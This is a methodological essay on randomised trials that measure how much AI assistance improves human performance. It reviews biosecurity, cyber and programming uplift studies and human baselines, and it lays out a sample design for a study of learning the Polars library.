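In the invented example, able people would take 30 minutes without AI and 15 with it, while less able people would take 60 and 30. Grouping people by both times gives the right answer, which is that AI has no effect on scores in either group. But researchers see only one of the two times for each person. They might assume that AI doesn't change who is faster than whom. The faster half of each arm would then contain the same kind of people, and both halves have an average score of 90. The assumption fails if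 AI speeds up slow people so much that they overtake others.

In *Principal Stratification*, Pearl (2011) questions how much the approach helps to estimate the effects researchers want to know. One limit is clear in the invented example, where nobody would take equally long with and without AI, so there is no group in which to measure the AI's effect at equal time. Principal stratification is better suited to problems such as dropout. Lee bounds, for instance, apply to people who would have stayed in the study in either arm.

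### Reporting results with and without time

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting outcomes "with and without time controls", because access to AI may make people more motivated, which would confound estimates of productivity. Reporting both is better than reporting only the adjusted result, but readers may mistake the adjusted figure for the AI's effect with the influence of time removed. In the invented example, the result is 0 without the control and −27 with it, so readers might conclude that the AI does harm that its speed hides.

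Comparing the results with and without adjustment for time is informative if researchers set the time themselves, or if it varied for reasons unrelated to the participants or the AI, such as a computer fault that cut some sessions short. The comparison can also be useful if good baseline measures make the assumptions of mediation analysis plausible. Otherwise, a difference between the two results mainly shows that time is related to both the score and having the AI, not which result is closer to the effect at equal time.

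Adjusting for time can still mislead when both arms took similar time on average. Montgomery and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and that a treatment can change individuals in opposite directions without changing the average. In Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, the arms took similar time overall, but someone who finished quickly with AI may have delegated the work, while someone who finished quickly without it was probably a good programmer.

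The guideline's advice to record active time, idle time and requests for help is sound, because researchers can report each of these as an outcome in its own right. In the invented example, they would report that the AI halved the time people took and left their scores unchanged.

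## How do safety evaluations handle time, training and prior knowledge?

A government worried about misuse needs an estimate for practised users. People set on causing serious harm would also keep trying after failing and obtain the best tools, so a short study with untrained novices can greatly underestimate their performance.

The shortfall can be large because a harmful project usually has several stages and fails if any of them fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five stages and that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next.

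| Person | Chance of passing each stage | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner without AI | 45% | 1.8% |
| Beginner with AI | 50% | 3.1% |
| Practised person without AI | 70% | 17% |
| Practised person with AI | 80% | 33% |

A trial with beginners would need more than 2,000 people per arm to reliably detect the difference between 1.8% and 3.1%. A smaller trial would probably find no significant uplift, and a trial of either size would miss the 16 points that AI adds for practised people. The control arm also needs practised people, because about half of the 31-point gap between practised AI users and beginners without AI comes from practice.

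Evaluators also disagree about how much participants should already know. People with some training in biology know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a new model will probably help them before it helps novices, and testing them would give an earlier warning. But novices far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small chance of success for each could add up to a larger risk. Most published trials have tested novices, who are also easier to recruit in large numbers.

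Safety evaluations have still had few participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human-participant studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including a randomised exercise with 15 teams, which found no significant uplift, and a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

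*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial in the list, with 153 participants. They were recruited around Boston and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attempted five laboratory tasks that together model a workflow for making a virus, using materials chosen so that they would not yield a dangerous one. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

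The trial gave both arms 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours per person, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks. Hong and colleagues also told them not to study the topics at home, which would have made their hours unequal.

Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment. The course covered prompting and detecting false answers, and used generic examples that didn't come from the study's tasks. As in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, the course can't explain a difference between the arms because everyone took it.

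Attendance was also similar in the two arms. People came to 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and 12 people in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm left early or missed too many sessions. Both arms had the same hours of practice, but the number of attempts differed because people who failed a task could try it again. For instance, those who succeeded at growing cells needed a median of four attempts without AI and three with it.

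The trial has weaker information on starting ability. It had no pretest of laboratory skill, and the researchers collected baseline surveys in the fifth session, after the AI arm had used the models for several days. Participants in the two arms reported similar past experience in biology (5.0 out of 30 with AI and 4.4 without), and a few days with a chatbot are unlikely to have changed those reports. The researchers tested non-verbal reasoning only at the end, in 127 people. Scores on that test predicted success at growing cells, so a reasoning test at the start would have helped balance the arms.

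### What the result can exclude

The primary outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The interval for the difference in percentage points is more informative, running from 9.9 points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, and forecasters surveyed had predicted an increase from 12% to 27%. The trial excludes gains that large for people like these, with these models and this much time. It doesn't exclude a doubling, because doubling the control arm's rate would have added only 6.6 points.

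With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Because so few people in either arm finished, the trial could easily have missed an effect important to a biosecurity official.

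Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. The upper limit matches that of the primary outcome by coincidence. This result is more favourable than the primary outcome because the model combines information from the separate tasks, and the AI arm had the higher success rate on four of the five. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the upper limit is valid only if the model's assumptions are correct.

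The clearest sign of a benefit was in the cell-growing task. In the AI arm, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the control arm (p = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the steps of the other tasks. A pass-or-fail outcome doesn't measure speed or partial progress, but an attacker with more than eight weeks could use the head start.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on prior experience in biology, but could test this only for growing cells, since too few people succeeded at most of the other tasks. For each extra standard deviation of experience, AI's effect on the odds of success was multiplied by 0.68 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36, p = 0.27). The benefit might shrink sharply with experience or grow by a third, and as with most tests of ability subgroups, the sample was too small to tell which. It also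 contained almost nobody with much experience, because the trial had excluded them, so the result can't be extended to trained biologists.

### Were these practised users?

People in the AI arm got a good deal of practice during the trial after the four hours of training, which alone seems too short to produce practised users. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over 37 sessions.

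Using the models this much didn't clearly make participants effective. About 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, though a photograph might have helped with their practical work. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but heavy use could reflect either skill with the tool or being stuck.

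Hong and colleagues suggest that more training might have helped, and that their result may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. The evidence on prior experience with language models doesn't support this, but it is too imprecise to rule it out. People who reported more experience appeared to benefit less from AI when growing cells, though the interval includes no difference (p = 0.12). Self-reported experience is also a poor measure of skill.

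Another explanation is that the models gave wrong answers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The analysis found that the models often gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 advised more accurately. A course in prompting would have helped only if it had taught people to notice the mistakes, which is difficult for someone new to the subject. A better model would remove some of the mistakes without any training for users. If this explanation is right, the result is out of date because models have improved, regardless of how much practice the users had.

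Hong and colleagues say that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The AI arm had an advantage because the companies' safety filters were switched off. The trial was restrictive in other ways, because neither arm could ask anyone for help online and participants had no particular reason to persist other than their pay. Participants also received the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

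Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on laboratory inexperience as protection, arguing that basic skills would be enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. The control arm gives their argument some support, because more than half of these novices learned without AI to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected them to find hard. But very few completed the whole sequence, so inexperience is still some obstacle.

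### Harder questions on a screen

Novices gained much more from AI in a study of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with little biology experience answer questions from eight problem sets, with either language models or the internet only. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet only (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

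The figure is an *odds ratio*. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. AI multiplied the odds by 4.16, which raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* mistakenly reports the figure as an accuracy uplift of 4.16. The error matters little when accuracy is this low, but if accuracy without AI were 50%, the same odds ratio would raise it to 81%, only about 1.6 times as high.

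The study allowed up to 13 hours for its longest problem, a virology design problem in several parts, and 1.5 to 6 hours for the other problem sets. AI made no detectable difference on the virology problem (people scored 58% without it and 53% with it), perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Long sessions therefore don't explain the large uplift, much of which appeared on multiple-choice questions with a 1.5-hour limit.

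People with and without AI had the same time limits, and could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly report. If people without AI gave up earlier, the difference in working time is part of the effect of having access to AI. More time might not have helped them much, because their scores hardly changed as they worked, while the scores of people with AI rose on most sets of problems.

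The sample is narrower than its 57 participants suggest, because ten people without a scientific background did six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI for two months, and the published counts imply that each did about 39 problems if they shared the work evenly. As in other crossover designs, participants could learn something from a model and later use it when working without AI, which would make the measured effect too small. The other 47 participants had scientific backgrounds and did the programming problems, and most of them did only one.

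### Novices with AI against experts without it

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert results, though the experts worked under quite different conditions.

| | Novices with AI | Novices without AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per question | Up to 90 minutes | Up to 90 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Resources | Internet and language models | Internet | Anything except language models and colleagues |
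| Score on a virology test | 28% | 5% | 22% |
| Score on a test about human pathogens | 41% | 10% | 31% |

The novices had three to six times as long as the experts. Experts may need less time because they already know much of the material, but they got only 22% of these questions right, so another hour of reading would probably have helped. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and 90 minutes can do better than an expert with no AI and at most 30 minutes, but not that AI made up for the whole difference in knowledge.

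Zhang and colleagues collected data that would allow a fairer comparison. Every participant submitted a best guess every 30 minutes, so the novices' first guesses could be compared with the experts' final answers. The novices would then have had 30 minutes, the most any expert was allowed, although some experts had only 15.

Effort is harder to match. Most of the novices who did the written questions were staff on hourly pay with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a difficult question. The same people worked in both conditions for the same pay, so pay doesn't explain the effect of AI on novices unless AI also made the work less discouraging. The description of the expert baseline covers time and resources but not payment, and a bonus might well have raised or lowered the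 experts' scores.

### When the model does better alone

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, the experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. On another set of laboratory research questions, the best model scored 61% and novices with AI 42%.

A novice who had pasted each molecular biology question into the best model and copied its answer would have roughly doubled the score that the average assisted novice achieved. This takes almost no skill with the tool beyond choosing the right model. The measured uplift is therefore well below what the software could already provide, and an evaluator interested in practised users should expect them to score at least as high as the better models do alone. (The best model is easier to pick after the results are in, so this overstates the point slightly.)

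The novices' behaviour helps explain the loss. Of those with AI, 83% tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Checking is a good habit, but someone who can't judge the subject may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. For the doctors in Pakistan who received planted errors, deferring led to worse results. Using AI well partly means knowing when it is more reliable than you are, and a benchmark on which the model usually outperforms the user rewards deferring without making that judgement.

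On one set, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This could mean that people contributed something on more open questions. But a few participants had recognised questions from that set online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using it early.

Testing a model alone is an inexpensive way to estimate what a competent user could do on written problems, but it is a much poorer guide to laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation from the same three companies and found a far smaller benefit. A multiple-choice test mostly requires knowing the right answer, which is only part of the work in a laboratory.

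### Ten people and careful notes

Some researchers doubt that trials like these should aim for statistical significance. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each participant could make two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure.

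On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed all three days. (One sentence in the paper implies two for the control group, but its results table shows three.) A laboratory test confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

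The researchers also helped participants who were stuck, so that everyone would get as far as possible. This lets evaluators learn more about the later stages, but it makes the arms more alike because an expert's hint can replace the help an AI would have given. A lone attacker would have no such expert, so the control group's success rate is probably higher than a lone attacker's would be without AI.

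Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't suit uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They recommend detailed observation at each step instead. In their early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Comparing success rates would not have revealed this error, which suggests a specific way to improve or limit the AI.

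However, observation can't replace a comparison. Watching people get confused by an AI's mistake doesn't show whether they were more confused than people reading a website. The variation between participants that Romero-Severson and colleagues describe is also why studies should randomise many of them.

Their rule for choosing a sample size has a similar weakness. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest testing at least 100 people with AI, to catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. But testing 100 people gives only a 63% chance of seeing any such success. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 people, and a single success still wouldn't show that the AI caused it.

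Romero-Severson and colleagues are more persuasive about choosing tasks. They want a procedure that almost nobody completes without AI, because AI has little room to help if most of the control group can finish. But a task can also be too hard. In Hong and colleagues' trial, so few people finished in either arm that the primary comparison had little power. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a way to ease this problem, which is to split a procedure into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. Every participant then provides information about the later segments. In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the task that depended on it.

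### Hacking with and without AI

The same difficulty affected RAND's cybersecurity trial, which the British government's AI Security Institute commissioned. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants came from different skill tiers so that the researchers could see who benefited and on which kinds of challenge. With about 78 people per arm, the 95% interval around an effect on an overall score would be about ±0.3 standard deviations before any adjustment for skill. Intervals within each tier would be wider.

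*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that this trial found no statistically significant uplift. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit on those challenges, because a novice who had no chance without AI and nearly succeeded with it would score zero both times.

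Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, then compared AI agents with humans and concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An agent carries out much of the work itself, so its user needs less skill at turning advice into action. This weakens the case for spending months training participants, at least for tasks done entirely on a computer. Such rapid change also means that an uplift trial finished in January could be a poor guide by April. The study doesn't compare people with and without agents, though, so it doesn't directly measure how much a novice would gain.

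### Which humans, and how much time?

Such comparisons depend on a *human baseline*, which is how well people perform the same tasks as an AI system. Mismatched time and knowledge distort a human baseline much as they distort measurements of uplift, though the baseline itself doesn't measure uplift.

Prior knowledge can change the result severalfold. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) timed people fixing real problems in METR's own software. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, who had years of practice with it but may have been no better at programming. A job that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. METR describes an AI model's ability by how long people need for the tasks it can complete, so the same model looks far more capable if the times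 come from contractors.

A company should use the contractors' times to judge whether an AI could replace a newly hired contractor, and the maintainers' times to judge whether it could replace a long-serving engineer. If a report says only that a task takes "a human" four hours, readers can't tell which comparison the figure supports.

Changing the time budget can even reverse a ranking. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, gave AI agents and human experts seven problems in machine-learning research. Newer models have long surpassed the ones those agents used, so the scores are out of date, but the reversal is still instructive.

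| Total time for each problem | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents, with four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts, with twice the best agent's score |

Testing only at two hours would have suggested that AI had overtaken experts, while testing only at 32 hours would have suggested the opposite. People probably spent much of the first two hours understanding the problem, while the agents could start trying solutions within minutes but gained less from extra time. A safety evaluation should use the amount of time that the threat allows, since two-hour results for either people or agents don't represent well what an attacker could do with months.

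Giving an AI and a human expert the same number of hours also doesn't equalize their effort, because the AI can run many attempts at once. An hour of the AI's work may cost much less than an hour of the expert's, so matching the two on money instead of time could produce a third ranking.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving human participants the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI. It proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which suits its goal of comparing AI with the general range of human ability. This sample would be a poor choice for a biosecurity test, because few people in it could answer any of the questions, and a model could outperform them without being able to replace a rare specialist.

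Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found widespread shortcomings in their design and reporting. In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, they advise researchers to define the population the baseline should represent, recruit enough people from it, and give humans and AI the same test items under comparable conditions. They also ask researchers to report who took part and what instructions, training and pay they received. With those details, a reader could easily see that Zhang and colleagues' experts had less time than the novices, and could ask whether the experts also had less reason to try.

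Exact matching is sometimes impossible. An AI may receive a question as text while a person uses a web page, or a test may be too long for an expert to sit in full. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers, in their reporting standard, to disclose important differences between the conditions for humans and AI. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. Earlier models are easy to test under identical conditions, but their scores show only whether a new model is better than an old one, not how either compares with a person who has had time to practise.

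## How would a well-matched study be designed?

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant helps people learn Polars, a Python library for analysing tables of data. The subject is harmless, and software can mark most of the work. AI could help or hinder learning here, since the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned less about a new library with AI, while the students in Contractor and Reyes's trial learned more about a new topic.

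*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, offers 33 guidelines for planning such a study, adapted from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Kelly and colleagues say the framework has not yet been validated, and they expect smaller teams to struggle with the cost. Nobody has piloted it or shown that following it improves studies, so each guideline has to be judged by the reason for it. Most of those reasons hold up for this study.

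### The question and the people

The study could recruit adults who program in Python but have never used Polars. The estimand would be the difference in average score on an unaided test the next day between people given access to the assistant during three hours of practice and people given three hours with only documentation and web search. The analysis would keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they use the AI.

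Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to name one primary outcome before they start, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. Unaided skill is the primary outcome here because the question is about learning. A study of assisted performance would need a different primary outcome, but the rest of the design could stay the same.

Contractor and Reyes advertised "a study on learning" and left AI out of the recruitment material, which avoids attracting AI enthusiasts. Participants still have to learn about the AI before they consent. If the researchers explain both conditions then, people who would refuse to work without AI can leave before random assignment, so their departure can't unbalance the groups.

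### Before the draw

Everyone first takes a one-hour pretest without AI. It doesn't cover Polars, because nobody knows any yet. School or college grades would be a poor substitute for the pretest. In Contractor and Reyes's control group, a grade average one standard deviation higher went with a test score only 0.22 standard deviations higher. A pretest that predicted scores no better than that would cut the required sample by only about 5%.

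A better pretest resembles the final test. Participants could read two pages of documentation for a small, made-up library and use it to clean and summarise a table. A pilot would give a rough estimate of how well these scores predict later ones. If a pilot with 40 people found a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.83, so cautious researchers would plan for a correlation below 0.7.

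Participants also report their past use of AI and write a few prompts for the researchers to grade. The researchers split people at the median on the pretest and again on AI skill, which makes four strata. Within each stratum, they take people in blocks of four and randomly assign one person from each block to each group. Kelly and colleagues recommend this kind of blocking for studies of fewer than 500 people.

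### Four groups and equal minutes

The draw decides separately whether someone practises with the assistant and whether she takes a course in using it.

| Stage | Groups with AI | Groups without AI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | No AI | No AI | 60 |
| Course | Half on the assistant, half on public speaking | Same split | 120 |
| Practice | Assistant, documentation and web search | Documentation and web search | 180 |
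| Unaided test, next day | No AI | No AI | 45 |
| Assisted test, same day | With the assistant | No AI | 45 |
| Unaided test, four weeks later | No AI | No AI | 30 |

Kelly and colleagues warn against bundling the AI with training, so half of each side takes a course on the assistant. The other half takes a course in public speaking, which lasts as long but teaches nothing about data. The course on the assistant should draw its examples from subjects other than data, such as planning a trip.

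The study defines equal practice as equal minutes, because most employers and teachers schedule learning by time. The exercises come in a fixed order, and there are more of them than anyone can finish, so fast workers don't run out. Researchers choose the first few so that nearly everyone in the pilot completes them. They report two scores for every participant, one on the topics in those early exercises and one on later topics. If the AI groups do better only on later topics, they probably gained by covering more topics, not by learning each one better.

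Practice should take place in a supervised room. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), participants worked in their own time, so the researchers couldn't enforce the time limit and had to rely on participants' own reports of how long they took. Software in the room can record active time, idle time, exercises finished, revisions and requests to the assistant. The study should report these measures as outcomes for each group. Adding them to the main regression would bring back the problems of adjusting for something the AI can change.

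Kelly and colleagues also want both groups to use the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group. In this study, everyone gets the same code editor with a side panel that holds either the assistant or a search box for the documentation. This design suits a question about the assistant itself. A company deciding whether to replace its current editor with one that has AI built in should let the interfaces differ, because it would be buying the new interface along with the AI.

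### Three tests

A study can't use the quality of assisted work as a measure of learning. Fan describes a trial with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much knowledge they gained.

The unaided test comes before the assisted one so that a last session with the AI can't affect the primary outcome. Holding it the next day gives people time to adjust to losing the assistant. The unaided test should include writing new code, explaining existing code and finding faults, since a test of only one of these could favour whichever group had practised it more.

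*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* includes a useful test of understanding. After writing an email about a business problem, people had to summarise the problem's root cause without AI, as if their boss had asked before reading the email. They also answered two multiple-choice questions, and their answers affected their pay. The equivalent here is to ask people what the last program they submitted does, which someone who had pasted in the assistant's code without reading it would struggle to answer.

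The test four weeks later shows whether any difference lasts, but only if people return for it. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 if they came only to the first session and $50 if they came to both, and 97% returned.

### How many people

Using the sample-size formula given earlier, a study needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.3², or about 175 people per arm, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.3 at the 5% significance threshold. A pretest that correlates 0.7 with the outcome reduces this to 89.

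Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81. They argue that early studies set precedents, and that the change cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. They also suggest planning for an effect size between 0.3 and 0.4 if the field has no benchmark.

| Effect to detect | Threshold | People per arm, no pretest | People per arm, pretest correlating 0.7 |
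|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 175 | 89 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 296 | 151 |
| 0.19 | 0.05 | 435 | 222 |
| 0.19 | 0.005 | 738 | 377 |

The table includes 0.19 standard deviations as a benchmark because Contractor and Reyes found that average effect when they combined 24 estimates from 14 other studies of AI and learning (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). An effect of 0.3 is therefore an optimistic target. A study with 151 people per arm would detect an effect of 0.19 only about 31% of the time at the stricter threshold.

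The stricter threshold also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. A study with 89 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 at the 0.05 threshold but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. In a safety evaluation, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues partly allow for this by asking researchers to treat *p*-values as a continuous measure of evidence and to report intervals. Readers can then use the interval to apply whichever threshold suits the decision.

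In the study of Polars, the two groups with AI form one arm, and the two groups without it form the other. At the 0.005 threshold, each of the four groups needs 76 people. If one person in ten drops out, the researchers need to start with 85 in each group, or 340 in all. Comparing the arms gives the average of the AI's effect on people who took the course and its effect on those who didn't.

### Why the question about training costs four times as much

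Testing whether the course changes the AI's effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall AI effect of the same size, because it compares two effects that are each estimated from half of the participants. The same is true of testing whether AI helps weaker performers more. Even with the pretest, detecting a difference of 0.3 between the AI's effects on trained and untrained people takes about 604 people per arm at the 0.005 threshold, or 356 at 0.05.

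The study with 304 finishers would detect such a difference slightly less than half the time at the 0.05 threshold. It should still report the estimate, with an interval of about 0.32 on either side, but an interval that includes zero wouldn't show that training makes no difference.

### What to cut when money is short

Each participant spends eight hours in the study, so a study of 340 people requires 2,720 paid hours. At the two rates that METR (2026) paid programmers, $50 and $150 an hour, paying participants alone would cost between $136,000 and $408,000.

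The first comparison to cut is the one between trained and untrained people. If everyone takes the course on the assistant before random assignment, the study needs only two groups, and all 304 finishers contribute to the estimate of the AI's effect on trained users. With four groups, only half of them would. The drawback of the two-group design is that researchers can't measure the course's effect. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* similarly dropped a planned group with prompt training because the sample was too small.

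If that isn't enough, the researchers can plan for a significance threshold of 0.05, which requires 178 people to finish the study instead of 302, and describe a result with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive. Dropping the delayed test would save only half an hour per person.

The pretest should stay, because it usually saves more time than it takes. It adds an hour to each participant's seven hours, but it reduces the study's total hours whenever its correlation with the outcome exceeds about 0.35. At a correlation of 0.7, the study needs two arms of 151 people and about 2,400 hours in total, compared with two arms of 296 and about 4,100 hours without the pretest.

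### Control participants who use AI anyway

It is harder to stop the control group from cheating than in a drug trial, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Between a quarter and a third of the control participants in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots cheated. If using the AI has an effect of 0.3 and a quarter of the control arm uses it as much as the AI arm does, the measured effect falls to 0.225. Detecting that takes about 270 people per arm instead of 151. If, in addition, only 70% of the AI arm uses the assistant, as at Middlebury, the study needs about five times the original 151 per arm.

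*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to limit AI use in the control arm, collected from researchers who had run such trials. They include locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate rooms, and different schedules for the two arms. The researchers also favoured paying people in ways that encourage compliance, although rewards for good answers may tempt the control arm to cheat. At Middlebury, two supervisors watched each room with a seating chart, and the software periodically copied students' writing to catch large blocks of pasted text. AI use in the control arm was close to zero.

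Some of the researchers also suggested removing people who break the rules, or offering an amnesty in which participants can confess without penalty and then be excluded. The amnesty would help show how many people cheated, but excluding them would undo the balance created by random assignment, because similar people would remain in the AI arm. Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main result. A second analysis can use the random assignment as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of actually using the AI.

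Some AI use in the control arm is hard to class as cheating. A search engine may put an AI-written summary above its results, and a code editor may complete lines with a language model. The researchers have to decide in advance whether the control arm keeps these features. Switching them off isolates the assistant's effect, while leaving them on gives a better estimate of what the assistant adds to the tools people already have.

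### Changing models and repeat studies

A fixed version of the model is best. If the company won't supply one, the researchers can recruit in waves and include all four groups in each, so that an update affects both groups with AI. They should compare people only with others in the same wave. They can also give the model the same set of questions every week to detect an unannounced change. The delayed test doesn't depend on the model, so the version has to stay fixed only from the course to the assisted test, a matter of days for each wave.

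By the time the results appear, readers will probably want to know about a newer model. One researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask for results on newer models as if a trial were a benchmark that anyone could rerun, when it would mean recruiting new participants. Recruiting only a new AI arm and comparing it with the old control arm would halve the cost, but participants would no longer be randomly assigned, and the newer ones might have used AI for longer. Publishing the tasks, course materials and marking scheme so that others can repeat the whole study is safer.

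Pilots help avoid wasting money on a flawed first attempt. In an early session at Middlebury, a faulty timer still showed time remaining after the 35 minutes had run out. An interviewee from an AI company suggested using AI agents as pilot participants, which could expose broken tasks cheaply but wouldn't show where people get bored or confused.

### Other ways to assign access

The study of Polars assigns AI by person and takes about a month. Three alternatives suit other questions:

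- A short trial with fixed tasks might last two hours. More people will agree to work without AI for an afternoon than for half of their working month, the condition that drove developers away from METR's second trial. The model is also unlikely to change. But such a trial mostly measures beginners with the tool, and can't follow learning over time.
- Assigning AI separately for each task needs fewer people, because it compares each person with herself. Suppose that everyone does ten tasks and that lasting differences between people account for 30% of the variation in task times. If AI helps everyone equally, assigning whole people takes about 5.3 times as many participants. A pretest would reduce that disadvantage. Assignment by task doesn't work for a study of learning, though, because what someone learns with AI on Monday stays with her when she works alone on Tuesday.
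- Staggered access gives everyone the AI eventually, but at different times. An economical version uses a company's own phased launch. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once anyway, so coordinating with academics would add little cost.

Staggered access works best if the company chooses the order at random. If it starts with its keenest teams, the groups will differ from the beginning. Basing the order on something like each region's server capacity is safer than starting with the keenest teams, though regions can differ too.

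Suppose a company gives its staff access to an AI in random order, a third each month. After one month, the first third has a month's experience and the others have none. After two months, the company can compare people with two months' experience, one month's and none. Once the last third gets access, no control group remains, so the company can never estimate the effect after three months of use.

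If the model changes after the first month, the first group's improvement in its second month could come from either practice or the update. The second group helps separate the two effects because it starts with the new model. Each group's first month can be compared with the same month for staff still waiting for the tool. Both groups have equal practice with the tool in their first month, so if nothing else changed, the difference between the two comparisons shows the effect of the update. Waiting staff can bias these comparisons by postponing difficult work until they get the tool.

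### Checking a published uplift figure

A reader can put the following questions to any claim that AI improved or harmed people's performance by some amount:

- Who took part, and how did researchers decide who got the AI? How many people left each arm after that decision, and why?
- What could the control arm use, including AI built into search engines and editors? How many people in it used AI against the rules?
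- Which version of the model did people use, with what safety filters, and did it change during the study?
- How did the arms compare on a test of starting ability? Did everyone take it before anyone had the AI, and how well did it predict the outcome?
- How many hours of training and previous AI use did each arm have? Did the control arm get the same course?
- Did the researchers fix minutes, number of tasks, a standard to reach or total time? How much of the others did each arm end up with?
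- Could people use the AI during the test that produced the figure? If not, how long had they been without it?
- Did pay or grades depend on the result, and equally in both arms?
- Does the figure describe everyone who was offered the AI or only those who used it?
- What are the units? Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it in Shen and Tamkin's trial, which is a fall of 17 percentage points but a quarter of the control arm's score.
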